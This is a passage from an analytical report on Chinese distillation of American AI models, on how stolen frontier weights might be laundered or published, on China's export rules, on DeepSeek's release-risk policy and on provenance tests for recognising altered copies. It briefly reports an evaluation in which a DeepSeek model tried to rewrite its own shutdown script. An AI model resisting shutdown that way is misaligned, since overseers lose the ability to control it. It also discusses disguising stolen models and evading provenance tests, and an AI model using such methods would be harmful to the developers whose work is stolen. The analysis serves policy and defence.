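Nathan Lambert, the American researcher who writes Interconnects, estimated in February that the companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The table applies his assumption to each company's exchanges with Claude, including Alibaba's later ones.

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Tokens at Lambert's rate |
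|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |

Lambert thought the February total could noticeably improve a model's later training, but DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. He suspected that a small team at DeepSeek had been experimenting without most of the company knowing. DeepSeek's share may be a little more useful than Lambert thought, since Epoch AI estimated that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Anthropic's figures also leave out whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI.

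The CNAS report on distillation draws a stronger conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that even divided among three companies, the tokens would exceed the 6.4 billion in R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". If the companies split the tokens equally, each would have roughly 8 to 20 times as many as R1's fine-tuning data, but DeepSeek's actual share would be smaller than that data. The American agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming, so some of the exchanges may not have produced training data.

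CNAS makes a better argument from the companies' behaviour. They compete in a very tough market, so putting so much effort into distillation would be a "remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help. This is fairly convincing for MiniMax, which followed Anthropic's releases within a day. It is less convincing for DeepSeek, because 150,000 exchanges are cheap enough to try even if they probably won't help much.

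In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after Kimi K3 came out, Lambert says distillation helps most when a developer uses a stronger model's answers to start teaching its own model a new skill, such as advanced physics, in which the American laboratories are far ahead. The developer then goes through a long process of filtering data and reinforcement learning. Developers now spend more of their effort on this later stage, so Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to.

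He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3. This doesn't necessarily contradict the American accusation, because Moonshot could have collected many of Fable 5's answers but had too little time to improve Kimi K3 much with them.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that losing the ability to distill American models wouldn't hamper Chinese companies much. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

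Benchmark scores don't show whether distillation narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. SCSP uses an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests, and reads approximate values off the chart. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The 3-point gap dates from the release of DeepSeek's R1, which the American agencies say was trained partly on distilled data. But good engineering could also have narrowed the gap, and SCSP warns that the scores don't show the cause.

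A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would be very expensive.

Kratsios conceded in the April memorandum that the copies do not match the full performance of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. He also wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear comparable at a fraction of the cost, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports. Most copies today probably do fall short of the originals, but a student model can overtake its teacher. Lambert gives the example of a version of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet that was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was partly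 because it had learned from Opus.

On this evidence, distillation was probably a useful shortcut for several of these companies and a substantial one for MiniMax and perhaps Alibaba. The number of requests is not enough to support the agencies' claim that distillation was the core of the companies' work.

### Publication and onward distillation

The accusations don't appear to have made these companies more reluctant to publish. DeepSeek unveiled its V4 model in the same week as the White House memorandum, as Asia Times noted, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 five months after Anthropic publicly accused it. CNAS found that the American cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all offering customers models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot despite the accusations.

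The consequences had been mild up to then. Just Security described the expected cost to a company of distilling an American model as "near-zero". American officials have since talked about sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July. A company that published a model built on stolen weights would have more to fear, so these cases might not reassure its managers much.

Once a company has published a model, other developers can run it on their own machines and distil from it without false accounts or a provider's limit on how many answers they collect. CNAS argues that one Chinese company's gains from an American model can spread this way to the rest of the Chinese industry.

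DeepSeek showed how well distillation works when it used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3 percent, according to figures Epoch AI collected. If OpenAI is right that R1 had itself learned from OpenAI's models, some of those models' ability had already passed through two companies.

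What is taken through distillation can also return to the United States. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's article, points out that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid equivalent use of GPT's or Claude's answers. Nobody has shown that anything Moonshot allegedly took from Claude ended up in Inkling, and Thinking Machines would have had no easy way to find out.

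The same thing could happen with a model built on stolen weights. Developers who had nothing to do with the theft could train on its answers and publish the resulting models, perhaps before anyone suspected where the original model came from. Models would lose some ability at each step, especially small ones. But Lambert notes that the best teacher is often not the strongest model, so a weaker copy might still be a good teacher.

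### Does state awareness suggest that a service would share its secrets?

The Chinese government could easily have known about the distillation without helping anyone do it. CNAS describes resellers openly selling access to American models and advertising it on Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao. The top seller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 sales. CloseAI, a large reseller, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. A US congressional committee found that major resellers, including CloseAI, send their traffic through the state-linked carriers China Telecom and China Unicom.

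CNAS also suggests that the campaigns may have been coordinated, because three companies with different aims used similar methods. But the companies might instead have bought access from the same kind of reseller. This explanation fits Anthropic's description at least as well, since the resellers ran the networks of false accounts.

The state risks little by tolerating distillation. If Anthropic closes a Chinese company's account, the company can buy another, and no Chinese agent or source is at risk. An intelligence service that handed over stolen weights would risk its access to the laboratory they came from. Officials who would never accept that risk might still let companies break an American firm's terms of service.

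Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the Chinese government would share stolen weights with a company. Suppose also that a government willing to share would tolerate distillation with 95 percent probability, and an unwilling one with 85 percent. Learning that the government tolerates distillation would then raise the chance of sharing from 30 percent to only about 32 percent. These figures are guesses, but the change will be small as long as both kinds of government would probably tolerate distillation.

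The distillation campaigns apparently continued after several public accusations, and there is no public sign that China punished any of the companies. This suggests that American complaints may not worry Beijing much, and that it may have fairly little diplomatic reason to keep stolen weights secret. Its intelligence service would still need to protect its sources and future access.

A company's existing relationship with the security services is more relevant. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and American officials who say the company has willingly supported military and intelligence operations. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect ties to the state for MiniMax and Moonshot. If the officials are right about DeepSeek, a security service looking for a trusted company might already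 have one. In these examples, though, the technology goes from the company to the state.

Stronger evidence would be a case in which an intelligence service gave an AI company something the service had collected, such as stolen passwords for an American laboratory or a copy of its training data. The public accusations of 2026 describe no such case.

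## Would a company publish a model built on stolen weights?

Chinese developers kept publishing strong models after American officials accused them of distillation, but publishing a model built on stolen weights would be riskier because anyone could examine it, including the laboratory the weights came from. A company's decision would depend on what it would gain from publishing, how much it knew about the model's origin and whether the Chinese government would allow it.

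### Why Chinese developers give models away

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama, an American open model. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives several reasons why they now publish their own models.

After DeepSeek won attention with R1, Chinese start-ups saw that a free model could help them find investors and hire talented people. Publishing the weights also helps companies that are short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own machines while the company uses its chips to train the next one. Alibaba has a further reason to publish its Qwen models, since people who build products on them may also buy its cloud services. Cheap open models also undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, which Chinese leaders might welcome as a reply to American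 chip controls.

All these reasons would apply to a model built on stolen weights. A near copy of the best American model would probably attract more attention than anything the company could build alone, but investors and recruits would be impressed only while they believed the company had built it. The pressure on American prices would last longer, because people could keep using the free copies after the theft became known. A government that cared mainly about that pressure might lose less from exposure than the company would.

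Alibaba's recent decisions show how quickly a company can change its mind about publishing. Earlier in 2026, it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, since Alibaba has more infrastructure for serving users than the start-ups do and wants to sell those users other services. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models. Like Moonshot, it also sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that run the model for their own customers.

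A company's past habits are therefore a weak guide to what it would do with a stolen model. It could sell access while the model was the best on the Chinese market, then publish it a year later when competitors had caught up. Revenue sharing would give the company another reason to publish, but also more to lose, since American partners would probably have to stop paying if the US government imposed sanctions.

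### Banerjee's argument against release

Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen frontier model, because it would be diplomatically costly for the world to know about the theft and the original developer could easily recognise its own work. For example, the developer could train a model in advance to react to a secret passphrase, then type the phrase into any suspicious model that appeared. (How well this would work on an altered copy is a separate question.)

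Publishing the weights could also keep the thieves from stealing again, although Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if they got many chances. A state that published the weights would lose any chance to sell them. Banerjee guesses that another country might pay over $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that the model would be worth that much if open models are only a couple of months behind.

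On this view, the most likely publishers are hackers who believe in open source on principle. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that such a group could steal a frontier model.

The diplomatic part of the argument is hard to test. American accusations over distillation had mild consequences at first, but China may now have more to lose. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents. A stolen American model published online would be an awkward early subject for both.

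A bigger weakness is that the state would usually not be the one publishing. A company would do it, and the company might know less than the state or care about different things. Suppose that publishing a model, instead of only selling access to it, would gain the company *G*. If someone traced the model to the theft, the company would lose *L*, and it puts the chance of that at *p*. Publishing pays if

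*G* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *G*/*L*

If a company would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain by publishing, it should publish only if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 10 percent. A company that doesn't suspect the model is stolen will put that chance at about zero, whatever the true figure is.

### A company that knows the origin

A company that knew it had a near copy of a frontier model would find it hard to justify estimating the risk of exposure at less than 10 percent. If it published the weights, the original developer could study them for years, including with tests invented after the release. Selling access through an API would be safer, because the company could alter the model or withdraw it.

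The intelligence service that supplied the weights would probably also attach conditions, and managers who published the model without permission could get into trouble at home as well as abroad. Publishing would also give the model to their Chinese competitors, who might have received nothing from the service.

A company therefore seems unlikely to knowingly publish a near copy while the theft is still secret. Publication becomes more plausible if the laboratory has already exposed the theft, if the United States has already sanctioned the company, or if newer models have made the stolen one unremarkable. A government might also order publication in a serious crisis to damage American AI companies' business, and the company's own interests would then hardly affect the decision.

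### A company that doesn't know

An intelligence service could give a company training data instead of weights, without telling it about the theft. The service would run the stolen model on its own computers, collect the answers and pass them on through a data supplier or a front company. Ten billion tokens of text take up roughly 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Chinese companies can already buy access to American models from resellers, so a batch of good answers of uncertain origin might not surprise anyone.

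The company would then train its model and publish it as usual. If an American laboratory complained, the managers could deny in good faith that they had received stolen weights. They might assume that the text came from ordinary API distillation, which their competitors were doing.

Banerjee's argument is much weaker here. A state worried about exposure would have good reason to disguise the stolen weights, and a company that didn't know they were stolen would have no special reason to keep the resulting model private. The service could hardly ask it to hold the model back without arousing suspicion. It could choose a company that rarely publishes, but Alibaba's example suggests that the company's policy might change.

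Disguising the model itself would be harder. The service could fine-tune the model to use a new name and say that it came from a military research institute. But the company's engineers would want to know who had trained it and on what data. They would probably notice an unfamiliar design or a strange way of dividing text into tokens, and some would suspect that the model was stolen. Managers who preferred not to ask might still publish it, but at greater risk than a company that had received only text.

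### A small model for the public and a large one for the company

A company that knew about the theft could keep the stolen model for its own staff, use it to train a smaller one, and publish only the smaller one. This would look normal because developers often publish small models trained on the answers of large ones, and Alibaba kept only the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed.

The company would get much of the publicity with less risk of exposure, because the published model would have its own weights. It would also still have the stolen model's full ability to itself. In the formula, both *G* and *p* would fall, and *p* might well fall further. (Whether the original developer could still trace such a model is another disputed question.)

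The training text would partly determine how much dangerous ability the small model kept. A company that wanted a good programming assistant might leave out biology altogether, but it would have trouble leaving out everything useful for hacking, since writing secure software and breaking into it require many of the same skills.

If stolen weights did lead to an open release, the published model would probably be distilled from the stolen one and weaker than it. The company that made it might have known about the theft and kept the original private, or might not have known. A nearly exact copy would spread more of the original's abilities, but a company has the most reason to keep such a copy private.

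### What Beijing could stop

Webster, who edits a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, argues that the Chinese government can certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently didn't think those models posed an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension, not a promise to keep publishing whatever the risk.

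Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change officials' minds. The state already checks people's identities online and watches the large platforms, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Webster considers hacking a more plausible reason. An American and British government analysis found that recent Chinese models were significantly worse than the best American ones at offensive hacking, but that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks. If a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos became public, criminals and hostile states could use it against China. People might also blame China for any disaster that followed, as many did over Covid. Webster adds that attackers would still need skill and computing power of their own, so a high score on a hacking test might not alarm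 Beijing.

A demonstration that a model could help make a biological or chemical weapon might also lead to new controls. Officials could still allow open releases but require developers, for example, to leave certain material out of the training data or train the model to refuse to help with such weapons.

Webster's last point may matter most for stolen weights. Because Chinese open models trail the best American ones, Chinese officials can expect the Americans to encounter any new danger first, and they may have time to block a release. Publishing a stolen copy of a current frontier model would remove most of this warning time, and publishing one that wasn't yet on sale might remove all of it. An official who knew the model was stolen would therefore have more reason to block its release than to block an ordinary Chinese one. But the officials who oversee AI companies might not know, because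 the intelligence service would want to keep the theft secret from them too.

According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

### The draft export rules

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until November 15.

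Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that the government proposed banning the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restricting the other 26. The proposed bans cover AI-driven generation of malicious code, while the proposed restrictions cover AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. According to the Chinese financial news outlet Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the draft bans also cover models trained on what China classes as "core data" and powerful agents built mainly for sensitive state uses.

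The main text of the announcement sets no size limit for models and leaves the technical details to an annex. The figure in the press, a restriction on models with more than two trillion parameters, comes from Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). That restriction would cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to People's Daily Online, but not DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. It also would not cover a stolen model with a trillion parameters, even if the model was dangerous.

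The limit would make little difference to open releases anyway. The announcement excludes technology that is already public, but it does not say how the government would treat future releases. A commerce ministry spokesperson explained that separately. This is how the draft would treat the main ways for a restricted Chinese model to reach users abroad:

| Route | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer has already published it | Outside the controls |
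| The developer newly publishes it | Needs a licence, which officials would grant more or less automatically |
| A foreign customer runs it on its own servers | Needs an export licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| Users abroad reach it through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |

Officials would therefore look more closely at a private transfer to one foreign customer than at a release to the whole world. This makes sense if they mainly want to support Chinese open models while keeping valuable technology from particular foreign buyers. It makes less sense as protection against terrorists, even though the spokesperson gave the risk of non-state groups obtaining malicious-code technology as one reason for the controls.

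The automatic licence presumably wouldn't apply to anything on the banned list. A copy of a frontier model might be able to write malicious code. That doesn't necessarily make the whole model a banned technology, but it might give officials a legal reason to stop a release if they wanted one.

### Registration

The government also introduced a temporary registration rule that took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they export them, and the rule also covers exports already under way. The commerce ministry lists four cases that require registration: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, a foreign party taking control of its owner, and any other case the ministry explicitly specifies.

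The list does not name open release, but companies seem to be registering their open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for publishing models and licensing them for use abroad. It also calls this an approval, which goes further than the announcement, since the ministry asks companies to register and does not describe any test they must pass.

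The companies finished within six days of the announcement, so officials probably didn't examine the models in any depth. The ministry mainly asks about the technology's exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and export value. These questions suit a sale better than a free download, and none would reveal that a model came from an American laboratory.

Registration could still help the state, because officials might learn of a release in advance. If the intelligence service knew that a company was about to publish a model built on weights the service had stolen, it could ask the ministry to delay the release. But the service would have to be watching the registrations and give the ministry some reason for the delay.

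### DeepSeek's risk policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published its rules for releasing models. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, describes a 12-page summary in which the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights. DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights.

DeepSeek assesses each model for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer the model or shut it down. Phoenix's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the evaluations cover what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its protections work.

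Before DeepSeek publishes any weights, it tests the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its online service. These filters can greatly change how a model behaves. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, and places it in one of three tiers in each area. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the fullest account of the tiers:

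| Tier | Ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

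A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after all protections with the most risk DeepSeek will accept. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can delay the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability. For L2 models, it also considers a staged release. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management, security, legal, policy and several other teams, and it can invite outside experts.

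### Which tier a stolen model would fall into

A faithful copy of a current frontier model would be L3 if the original was among the leaders, because matching the best closed models is enough to qualify. A copy of a stronger, unreleased model would also be L3. Distilled models could fall into any tier.

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A stolen copy of the closed model also scores 80, so it is L3. A large student model trained on its answers scores 70 and is L2, while a small one scores 55 and is L1. If another company then publishes an open model that scores 75, the large student drops to L1, although its score hasn't changed. If a new closed model scores 90, the stolen copy drops to L2.

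DeepSeek's tiers therefore measure how far a model is ahead of others, which is only partly related to how dangerous it is. This makes some sense because publishing a model adds less risk if people can already download something similar. But an L1 model could still be dangerous if the best open model was. A company could also wait for the frontier to advance and then publish its stolen copy under less strict conditions.

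The policy's tests are useful even if the company doesn't know where a model came from. If an intelligence service secretly gave DeepSeek training data from a stolen model, and the resulting model was unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, DeepSeek could discover that ability and hold the model back without learning about the theft.

### What depends on the company's judgement

DeepSeek sets its own red lines and decides whether a model is safely below them. It uses expert judgement, not fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. The company calls the policy an internal framework, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), so an outsider would have little way of enforcing it. Liu questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

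The tests may also miss part of the danger. The published accounts describe DeepSeek switching off the filters on its servers, but they don't mention fine-tuning the model to remove its trained refusals, as a determined user could. A model that refused most questions about weapons might look safer in such a test than it would be after its release.

The policy would make it harder for a company to hide a theft. Committee members from several departments would want to know why the model had suddenly reached the level of the best American ones, and the analysis would leave written records that someone could leak. The company could skip the procedure, but DeepSeek has said that future releases will come with a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. Outsiders would notice if that statement was missing or vague.

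Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the tiers apply to DeepSeek's "self-developed" unreleased models. Taken literally, that wording might exclude a model built on someone else's weights. But a company that presented such a model as its own could hardly claim the exemption in public.

The policy covers only DeepSeek. According to ChinaTechNews, it is the first in China designed specifically for open-weight releases. If DeepSeek refused to publish a model, an intelligence service that wanted it published could give the weights to a company with looser rules.

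## Could the original developer recognise its model after it has been altered?

A company that published a model built on stolen weights would risk the original developer recognising it. Banerjee thought recognition would be easy. The research mostly supports this if the copy keeps the stolen weights and the developer can download the suspect model's weights. If the company only sells access through an online service, the developer can only test the model's answers, and those tests are wrong more often.

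A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model descends from another. Many rely on a fingerprint, a trait that nobody planted in the model and that its descendants tend to keep. A watermark is a hidden mark that a developer plants.

These methods work best on models that inherit the stolen weights. The company might fine-tune the weights, merge them with another model's by averaging the two or combining their layers, or compress them by storing each number less precisely or cutting parts out. (A student trained only on the stolen model's answers is a harder case.)

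### Why unrelated models don't match

A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit calculates one number from the layer's input. Training gives the units useful roles, but which unit gets which role is arbitrary. If two teams trained separate models on the same data, unit 5 might respond to French text in one model and unit 900 might do so in the other. Anyone who compared unit 5 in the two models would find no resemblance beyond chance.

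Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights instead of new random ones, and thousands of units keep roughly the same weights and function. The original and fine-tuned models therefore match position by position, which would practically never happen if they had been trained separately.

Two models can behave alike without one being derived from the other. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) count two models as independent if their training began from separate random starting weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. They also found that comparing outputs can mislead. CodeLlama's predictions differ more from Llama 2's than the original Llama's do, even though Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further and trained the original Llama separately.

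### An independence test, step by step

Zhu and colleagues' test uses the fact that the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. Shuffling the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Because the starting weights were random and training treats every unit alike, training was just as likely to produce the shuffled version as the real one.

The original developer can then test a suspect as follows:

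1. Measure how close the original's weights are to the suspect's, position by position.
2. Make 99 copies of the original, each with its hidden units in a different random order.
3. Measure how close each shuffled copy is to the suspect.
4. Rank the original among all 100 versions.

If the suspect is unrelated, the original's true order has no special connection with it, and the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If the suspect descends from the original, the true order should fit much better than any shuffled one. Leaving ties aside, the p-value for *T* shuffles is

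p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as close to the suspect as the original) / (*T* + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.01, however closely the two models match. An unrelated model would get that value once in 100 tests, so a developer that checked 300 unrelated models should expect about three false alarms. More shuffles allow smaller values but take more computing.

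The p-value is exact because it comes from the shuffling, not from an estimate of how similar unrelated models usually are. It also depends only on how the developer trained its own model, so the developer doesn't have to believe anything the suspect model's maker says about that model.

A faster version avoids the repeated shuffling. It pairs each hidden unit in the original with the most similar unit in the suspect. If the models are related, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they are unrelated, the pairs are random. A standard formula gives the probability that unrelated models would produce the observed agreement by chance. The test then combines the results from all the layers.

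Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 public models with the same design as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test found all 69. The p-values for related pairs were about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, which is roughly the smallest positive value a standard computer number can hold. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2's weights and had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

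The test has also identified a leaked model. It confirmed that Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests found no convincing evidence that the two models were related.

### Copies with a different design or a deliberate disguise

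The exact test can miss a copy if its maker has changed the design or disguised it. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for these cases. It matches the two models' hidden units twice, using two sets of measurements from the same layer, and checks whether the matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings should agree even if someone has altered the layout.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as real p-values would be, and its results for every related pair were almost zero. The test still recognised a model after the researchers replaced individual layers with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job. It also identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 had gone into a smaller, pruned model, and found parts of a Mistral model in StripedHyena, a hybrid that combined some of Mistral's layers with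 others.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a separate method that compares two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in their vocabularies. The method finds the rotation that best lines up one model's embeddings with the other's. This rotation looks random for unrelated models, but if one model descends from the other, it is close to no rotation at all or to a simple reordering.

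The method needs only one pair of tables at a time, so it works on a modest computer without running either model. It separated related from unrelated models perfectly on a public benchmark. It also recognised pruned models and small models that their developers had expanded into larger ones.

Giving the copy a new vocabulary does not reliably disguise it either. The researchers replaced a small Qwen model's embeddings with new ones trained for a different set of tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, when the new embeddings were still poor, the method found no significant match. By 3.3 billion, it matched 828 of the model's 896 channels (the positions in each embedding), and soon afterwards all of them. Random noise strong enough to ruin a model's test scores barely weakened the match.

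When three models are related, Zhang and Goldstein's method can't yet determine which came first or which two are closest. This may matter little for a closed frontier model, since nobody outside the company should have a model related to it. The developer could also usually show from its own records that its model came first.

If a company published the weights of a fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy, the original developer would very probably recognise it. The developer would only have to think of checking, and a new model that suddenly matched its own would be an obvious one to test.

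### Testing a model through its answers

Recognition is less certain when the company keeps the weights on its servers. The original developer still has its own model and records, but it can examine the suspected copy only by sending it questions and studying the replies.

Researchers usually report two measures of how well a query test works. The false-positive rate is how often the test flags an unrelated model as a descendant. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair of models scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

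**The order of the training data.** A language model retains all its training text to some degree, but it retains text from later in training slightly better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names its test after the palimpsest, a parchment that was scraped clean and written on again but still shows faint traces of the old text.

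Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random. The original developer can measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each of a sample of passages, and check whether passages that came later in training tend to get higher probabilities. An unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, even if it was trained on the same passages in another order. As with the shuffled hidden units, this test gives an exact p-value.

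The pattern is faint, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. The researchers used 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models. They tested 41 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

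The trace also survived further training. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens since the pass through the data that the researchers were testing for, but they could still detect the trace with 256 million tokens of queries, at a p-value below 10⁻⁴. Those queries would cost a developer about $256 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The test also works when a service returns only text, because the developer can estimate the probabilities from the model's replies.

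The test also revealed an apparent labelling mistake. The documentation for one widely used Pythia model says that duplicates were removed from its training data, but the test strongly suggests that the model was trained on the version with duplicates.

This test works well for telling a descendant from a model that merely had similar training, but less well for telling apart two descendants of the same training run, since both inherit the same order. A laboratory that made several products from one base model would learn that the suspect model came from that base, but not necessarily which product the thieves had copied.

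*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compares models by their characteristic mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The developer finds questions that its own model answers wrongly but consistently, whatever the order of the options, and that unrelated models seldom get wrong in the same way. It then counts how often the suspect model makes the same mistakes.

Choosing the questions carefully makes a large difference. In one demonstration, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model agreed with its parent on 32 of 40 random questions, and a separate Qwen model agreed on 21. With 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned version agreed on 39 and the separate model on 10.

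Across 770 pairs from 56 public models, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, it identified 87.8 percent of the related pairs. A developer that screened 500 unrelated services at that rate should expect about five false alarms. Stemma did slightly better, at 93.5 percent, in a test where models ran with different instructions and settings, as they would in commercial products.

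Stemma flags any model from the same lineage, so a match doesn't identify the direct parent. The researchers also assumed that the suspect model's owner was not trying to evade the test, which is doubtful for a company hiding a theft.

**Likely next words.** *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested 32 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 250 prompts, such as unfinished sentences. For each prompt, it listed each model's 20 most likely next tokens and measured how much the lists overlapped. Two lists that share 10 tokens, for example, contain 30 different tokens between them and score 10/30, or 0.33.

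The main results use a layer just before the output, which only someone with the weights can see. But the method grouped related models slightly better when it used the final output, with an AUC of 0.90, and it still reached 0.87 with only the top five tokens. Compression did little harm, though 4-bit compression left little margin. A model stored at 8 bits per number had a similarity score of 0.92 with its uncompressed version, and models stored at 4 bits scored 0.82 to 0.85. The most similar pair of different models scored 0.81.

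TokenPrint often ranks a closely related model above the true base. In a test on five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, the true base was among the two best matches every time but came first only once. In the other four cases, a different model from the same broad family ranked higher.

Models trained on the same data can also look as if they share weights. Models with identical training data but no weights in common scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases and 0.22 for models with no known connection. Frontier developers all train on much of the same internet text, so a high score would justify little more than further investigation.

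Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, describe a method that produces a set of possible ancestors for a suspect model instead of a single answer. It compares the suspect model's responses with those of many candidates. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than chance would explain, the method adds it to the set and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate passes the test.

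With enough prompts, the set should contain every true ancestor at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers assembled 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96 percent of cases and averaged 2.1 members.

The guarantee covers the risk of leaving out a true ancestor, but someone accused of theft would worry more about the set including a model that isn't an ancestor. The trial was a fairly easy test of this, because the researchers filled the rest of each pool with randomly chosen unrelated models. A sibling of the true parent could easily end up in the set.

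The tests require different things of the developer and of the suspect's service:

| Test | What the original developer must hold | What the suspect's service must return |
|---|---|---|
| Training order | Some of its training text and a record of the order | Token probabilities, or text from which to estimate them |
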